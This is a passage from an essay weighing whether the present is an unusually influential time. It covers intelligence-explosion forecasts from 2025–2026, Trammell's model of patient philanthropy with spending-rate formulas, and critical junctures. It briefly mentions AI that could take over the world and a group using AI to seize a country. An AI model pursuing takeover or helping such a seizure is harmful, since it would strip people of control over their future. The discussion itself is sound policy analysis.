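He admitted that he should have tested this more formally, which matters because an informal list of successes is likely to leave out failures. He also said that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his views and tend to expect broad trends to continue. A better test exists for the detailed predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Lifland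 and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They had most of the qualitative developments right.

MacAskill's other reasons concerned AI itself. By 2025, models did fairly well on tests of machine learning research, the ability that matters most if AI is to improve AI. Researchers had also documented fast growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. Investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. MacAskill therefore expected unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years.

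The point about investment fills a gap in his earlier case. Fast economic growth could not show why this century should matter more than the next few, but a one-time rise in investment is a reason to single out a particular decade. The point also implies that progress may slow if investment levels off before AI has begun to automate research.

### Decisions that later AI systems cannot make for us

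In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reject the argument that an intelligence explosion strengthens the case for waiting because people could leave the hard problems to much wiser AI systems. They expect AI to produce at least a century of technological progress in a decade, while people and institutions go on making decisions at about the same speed. If the events of the last century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

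They agree that some work can wait. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. But other problems will arrive before any AI system is good enough to solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. More advanced systems could not easily restore the balance of power afterwards, because that group would control them.

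Some solutions are available only briefly, during what political scientists call critical junctures. The United States and China could agree today that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that each would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of it. Once the winner is known, it has no reason to share. Countries are also expected to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

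These cases are a direct reply to the inductive argument. Later decision-makers may be much better informed, as MacAskill predicted in 2022, and still have less influence because the best opportunities have gone. New technology will also create opportunities, so the cases do not show that opportunities are disappearing overall. But they do give a reason to act early on particular problems, even for people who expect to know much more in ten years.

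### The evidence in late 2026

Concern about an intelligence explosion is now common among leading AI scientists. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set one off, and in urging governments to act.

The strongest evidence came in November, when METR, an independent evaluator that had spent three months inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months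 earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel previously thought AI was most of a decade away from matching the best experts in every field, but he now expects this by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

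Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put Erdil's estimate of the chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects the gains to compound, but Erdil doubts the evidence justifies much confidence that they will continue for long. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

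Ord, who defended a high prior against MacAskill in 2019, is now the more cautious of the two about AI. In a conversation Wiblin recorded on July 2, 2026, Ord said that AI improving itself probably would not cause an intelligence explosion, though he found one credible. He thought a system could become extremely intelligent inside a data centre and still lack the experience needed for senior jobs, which might take six months to 20 years to acquire. His median date for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world was 2038. These views predate METR's findings, which are the best evidence on the

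question.

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Ord gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for the same development. He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrower range. He thinks people should prepare for AI that comes early, when the world is least ready, but that some should also start projects that take a decade or more to pay off. For example, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It started in 2009 and took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members.

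MacAskill's hinge claim concerns the people living now, most of whom can expect to see 2040. It therefore makes little difference to the claim whether the forecast of 2027, 2038 or 2040 is right, but the date matters a great deal to someone deciding what to do next year.

### Whether this evidence answers the low prior

MacAskill originally objected that the arguments for the hinge claim rested on neither data nor well-understood trends. Arguments about AI now have that kind of support. His suspicion that people exaggerate the importance of their own time is also somewhat less persuasive now, because no earlier generation could measure machines speeding up the design of newer machines.

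This is enough to make the restricted hinge claim plausible, at least when applied to centuries. The prior for this century is then 1 in 10, so evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 would raise the probability to 50%, and the findings of 2026 could reasonably be that strong.

The original claim needs evidence millions of times stronger, even on MacAskill's cautious estimate of the future population. Forecasts of AI cannot supply it, because in a vast future many later generations might see equally convincing signs that some other technology was about to determine the future. In the interview, MacAskill did not recalculate the prior or say what was wrong with it. He instead gave reasons to trust a different kind of reasoning, which leaves the argument from the prior unanswered. Someone who accepts Shlegeris's point about how early we live has a better answer, because on that view early people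 are more likely to be influential than the prior implied.

But anyone who keeps the tiny prior has to explain the forecasts. Even Erdil, the sceptic in Patel's debate, gives an intelligence explosion about a 20% chance within a few years. If an explosion would settle the whole future and people today could affect how it goes, the tiny prior implies that this estimate is far too high. It is easier to argue that an explosion might leave the largest decisions open, or might settle them in a way that nobody now can change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* weakens the second argument by describing agreements that governments could reach today. Influence, as MacAskill defines it, also depends on how much an extra donation would improve the chance of such an agreement.

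## Whether to spend now or wait

A donor who is unsure that the present is the best time to spend can invest instead. Philip Trammell, the economist whose model is the basis for MacAskill's definition of influence, argues that donors who care about the far future should usually invest. His argument applies even if influence never rises. He thinks patient people gain by investing and waiting, so spending now does more good only if the present is unusually influential.

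### Why a patient donor gains by waiting

Money invested at 5% a year grows about 130-fold in a century. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020) uses this rate in its introduction, where $1,000 becomes $17 million after 200 years. But helping people usually costs more in a richer world, so Trammell compares the return on investment with the yearly rise in the cost of doing good.

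He expects the return to be higher nearly always, because most people are impatient. They care less about their welfare in ten years than their welfare today, and less about their descendants than themselves. Suppose helping someone will cost 4% more next year and people also discount next year's welfare by 2%. They will want about $1.06 next year in exchange for a dollar now. A donor who cares equally about both years can lend at that rate and do about 2% more good by waiting. Over 200 years, 2% a year compounds to a factor of about 52, which is a fairer measure of the gain than 17,000.

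Land prices show the same pattern. Trammell says a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land. Someone who buys land and leases it out for a century therefore pays a net cost of only about 10% of the price to control it after that.

Trammell also works through an extreme case, which he does not recommend as a plan. After 279 years, a fund earning 4.4% a year would be 165,000 times larger, while investors in rich countries would be about 250 times richer if their incomes grew by 2% a year. He calculates that giving the fund to those investors would create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. The calculation assumes that extra money always improves people's lives at least a little, and that helping the worst off has no special moral priority.

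### When other donors are less patient

Most causes have several funders, and an extra dollar does less good when the others are already spending a lot. Impatient funders spend heavily at first and leave little for later, so a patient donor's money does the most good after they have spent most of their money.

Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, finds that a patient donor should often invest everything until they are rich enough to pay the other funders to follow a more patient schedule. The smaller the donor's initial share of the money, the larger their proportional gain from doing this, with no upper limit.

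In answers on the EA Forum page *Phil Trammell*, Trammell estimated how long a patient donor should wait before spending. If a perfectly patient donor and a typically impatient one start with equal funds and are the only people interested in a narrow cause, the patient donor should start spending after about fifty years. If the aim is to raise human consumption in general, the donor should wait until the fund owns a large share of the world's wealth, which might take a thousand years. Trammell added that the fund would probably never grow that large, but that trying would still maximise expected welfare.

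A fund with a 0.5% chance of failing each year has a 78% chance of lasting fifty years but less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand. A thousand-year plan therefore depends on a small chance of an enormous payoff. Someone who distrusts such bets can reject it and still accept a fifty-year one.

### How much to spend each year

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes the simplest version of the model, in which a cause has only one funder. The donor's money grows at a rate r, and the donor discounts later good at a rate δ. The donor chooses how much to spend at each time, x(t), to maximise

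U = ∫ e^(−δt) u(x(t)) dt.

Here u is the isoelastic function from MacAskill's definition of influence. It depends on h, the influence of the time, and η, how fast returns diminish. At η = 1, it becomes a logarithm, so doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar. A follow-up essay, *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, bases δ on the chance that the money becomes worthless because an existential catastrophe occurs, someone seizes the money, or the people in charge stop sharing the donor's values.

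If influence is constant, the best plan follows from two conditions. First, the donor must gain nothing by moving a dollar of spending from this year to next. The dollar earns r but loses δ. If yearly spending grows at a rate g, the dollar also loses ηg, because it comes on top of more spending. So r = δ + ηg, and spending should grow at (r − δ)/η. Second, a fund that spends a share s each year grows at r − s, and spending stays a constant share of the fund only if both grow at the same rate. This gives

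s = r − (r − δ)/η = (rη − r + δ)/η.

At η = 1, the share of a fund that a donor should spend equals δ, regardless of the interest rate. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes the donor richer later, when an extra dollar does less good, and the two effects cancel. The 17,000-fold growth therefore does not affect the share.

For example, a donor might have a $100 million fund that earns 5% a year. If the yearly chance that waiting proves useless is 0.5%, the donor should spend $500,000 in the first year, and the fund will grow by 4.5% a year. If the chance is 10%, the donor should spend $10 million in the first year, and the fund will halve about every 14 years. American law requires foundations to pay out at least 5% a year. When η = 1, that requirement suits only a donor whose discount rate is at least 5%.

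Other values of η change the answer a lot. With a 5% return and a discount rate of 0.5%, the share rises to 2.75% at η = 2. At η = 0.5 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no best plan, because the donor could always do better by waiting longer.

In the formula, a 3% yearly fall in influence has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to δ, so the donor with a discount rate of 0.5% should spend 3.5% a year at η = 1. If influence rises, the donor should subtract the yearly increase from δ instead.

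In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell said that the case for spending now does not require this to be the most important century ever. Being the most important of the next ten centuries might be enough, because a fund is unlikely to survive much longer than that. But he would still invest rather than spend now if influence were going to stay high for 400 years, since a fund could do far more in year 350.

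Trammell added that a known danger might not favour spending now. If everyone believed there was a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, lenders would demand about 1% more interest, which would compensate the patient donor for the risk. The argument fails if investors overlook the danger, or if they see it but cannot do much with their money before it arrives.

### Funds that fail or change their purpose

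Few historical examples of very long investments are encouraging. Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest for centuries. As Trammell recalled in the interview, Philadelphia spent its share after about 100 years, and Boston put its share in bonds with low returns. Another man set up a trust to enrich his descendants in a thousand years. His children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would take over the world, and the judge let them have the money.

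Trammell replies that family trusts are a poor guide, since foundations and religious institutions have done much better. He looked briefly at institutions founded over the past thousand years that had clear values and explicitly aimed to last. They tended to keep their money and purpose for about 200 years, which suggested a yearly failure rate of about 0.5%. He called this estimate very tentative. It may be too low, because institutions that failed early are less likely to appear in the records.

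He also argues that uncertainty about the failure rate favours waiting. If the rate is certain to be 5% a year, a fund has a 0.6% chance of surviving a century. If it is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the chance is about 50%. So although many past endowments failed, a carefully designed one could still have a good chance of lasting. But this argument only works if there is a real chance that the failure rate is close to zero, and a few successful foundations are weak evidence for that.

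Trustees can also follow a founder's wishes too faithfully. The Rhodes scholarships, for example, originally excluded women. Trammell thinks founders must balance the risk that trustees misuse their freedom against the risk that the founder was wrong. MacAskill claims that later people will know more, but a fund benefits from their knowledge only if its rules let them act on it.

### Whether recipients could invest for themselves

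In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) asks why a donor should invest on other people's behalf. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people and they invest it at 7% a year, they will have $8.68 trillion in a century, the same amount as if the donor had invested it and given it to them then. If the recipients would rather spend the money on food or medicine, that is probably better for them.

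Trammell answered that people save too little for their descendants. He wants to do what is best for people and their descendants together, which requires more patience than the people alive now would choose. This aim is coherent but paternalistic, so a donor who gives weight to people's own choices will find his argument weaker.

Bouchard also compares the number of lives saved. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million people today. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.2 million. Trammell replied that his argument implies that some later date is probably better than now until patient donors provide a large share of the funding, but not that donors should wait exactly 100 years. In 2020 he had similarly argued that if a poor region is growing faster than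 the interest rate, donors should help it now rather than in a few years, but that such growth cannot last forever.

### Research and new supporters as investments

Money spent on recruiting other donors may grow faster than money in shares. Trammell agrees and counts this as investment, but only if the recruits also save or recruit others. If they spend everything the next year, the growth stops. Recruiting can also divert money from something nearly as good, whereas ordinary investment helps create new wealth.

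Trammell is more doubtful about research. A discovery that makes all later giving 1% more effective works like an investment, but its return still has to beat the interest rate. If the findings will matter only in a hundred years and the work takes twenty, a donor can invest the money for eighty years and then pay for much more of it. Research on when to give is an exception, because its results could change what donors do now. Trammell does such research himself, and admitted that he had not calculated whether it was better than investing.

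### Waiting while AI advances quickly

Bouchard also asked what someone would have to assume about advanced AI for the case to fail. Trammell replied in December 2025 that he had considered such issues in his longer written argument and thought they "probably don't outweigh" his central point about impatience, though he acknowledged that they might.

Fast AI progress could raise both the return on investment and the chance that waiting proves useless. In the simple model at η = 1, only the second change affects how much to spend.

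MacAskill nevertheless recommends that large donors wait, though only for a few years. He and Tom Davidson, who both work at the research organisation Forethought, say in its podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) that investments could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold because markets have not priced in transformative AI. They also expect charities to expand more easily once AI can replace scarce staff. They advise spending most of the money during the intelligence explosion, not before it. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may depend on lessons that take years to learn, however much AI labour is available.

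Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30% to 50%, partly because many other donors already hold shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor could provide $1 billion of this year's $2 billion in funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, other donors' AI wealth may have grown just as fast, and they may be giving $1 trillion a year. The donor's share of funding would then fall from half to about 1%. New organisations also need time to find out what works, so early grants create some of the opportunities that later money will fund.

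A commenter on the same post quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that by the time the investments pay off, humanity will either have already lost or have plenty of funding. Carol N suggests that the disagreement is partly about values. MacAskill believes that even if humanity survives, some possible futures are far better than others, so he sees more that later money could influence.

MacAskill's argument about scarce staff is stronger than his argument about returns, because a donor gains little from growth that every other donor shares. But even cheap AI researchers are useful only until the important decisions have been made. A donor who waited until 2029 would be too late to support an agreement that governments will accept only before they know who has won the race to superintelligence.

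Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, has tried patient philanthropy through its Patient Philanthropy Fund. The fund opened with $1 million and will become an independent charity once it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it then has at least $10 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. By November 2026 it had about $3.25 million invested, according to the charity's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Trammell sits on the fund's management committee.

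The fund makes one small grant a year to keep its staff in practice and otherwise waits for an extraordinary opportunity. In September 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, which evaluates AI systems. The fund is still open, but it is too small and too new to test whether an endowment can keep its purpose for a century.

### Critical junctures

Political scientists use a less demanding concept, the critical juncture, which is a relatively short period when choices are much more likely than usual to determine a lasting outcome. Capoccia and Kelemen developed the idea in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (*World Politics*, 2007). They were writing about institutions such as political parties, unions and systems of government, which tend to become harder to change once people have organised their lives around them.

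One example is which side of the road to drive on. After some years of uncertainty, Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. Once everyone drives on the right, nobody gains by switching alone. Economists often explain such outcomes as the sum of many small accidents, but Capoccia and Kelemen emphasise the decisions of powerful people.

Some scholars judge a juncture by two comparisons. First, they compare the probability that people's choices will affect the outcome during the period with the probability before and after it. If that probability is normally 5% and rises to 40% for a few years, the jump is large. Second, they compare the length of the juncture with the length of its effects. A decade can be a juncture for an outcome observed a century later, but not for one observed a year later.

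Their definition of a critical juncture excludes some dramatic changes. If pressure builds for decades until an institution collapses, the collapse is a tipping point, but choices made at that moment may matter no more than earlier ones. Likewise, if competition and cheaper computing will produce much the same result whatever people decide about AI, even very rapid change is not a critical juncture.

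A juncture is critical only for a particular outcome. A crisis may transform a country's party system while leaving its courts as they were. A crisis can also be a juncture even if it ends without any change. Capoccia studied such crises in European democracies between the world wars, where leaders made decisions that helped prevent a collapse. Junctures can also recur. The political scientists Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced West European party systems to three junctures in each nation's history.

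The hinge claim is much stronger than the claim that the present is a critical juncture, because it ranks the present above almost every other time. If a country has three ten-year junctures in 300 years, a randomly chosen year has a 10% chance of falling in one. MacAskill's cautious prior for the hinge claim was 1 in 100 million. So ordinary evidence can persuade someone that they live in a critical juncture, even if it could never persuade them that they are among the most influential people ever.

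Critical junctures are hard to recognise as they happen. Researchers usually start from a lasting outcome and trace it back, and Capoccia and Kelemen warn that this can make them overlook crises that ended without change. But a donor has to judge before the outcome is known. Even at a juncture, money may not help. Trammell doubts that donations could have done much during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when a few national leaders made the decisions.

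### When another opening may come

If critical junctures recur, a donor can miss one and use the money at the next. Suppose the next juncture is fifty years away, the good the fund can do grows by 2% each year, and the fund has a 0.5% chance of failing each year. If that juncture is as influential as the present one, waiting does about 2.1 times as much expected good as spending now.

The present opening might end in value lock-in, after which the money could achieve nothing. On the same assumptions, spending now is better if the chance of lock-in exceeds about 52%. But if the present opening is three times as influential as the next, spending now is better even with no chance of lock-in. The donor can reach this conclusion without believing the hinge claim, because they are comparing the present only with the next opening in which they could spend the money.

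A period that might fix the values of the whole future has much longer-lasting effects than one that might change a party system, so it is likely to be more influential if donors can affect the result. Even a modest chance of lock-in can then justify spending now. A large foundation may still want to keep part of its money, because its first grants will usually do more good than its last and the opportunity may pass without any values being locked in.
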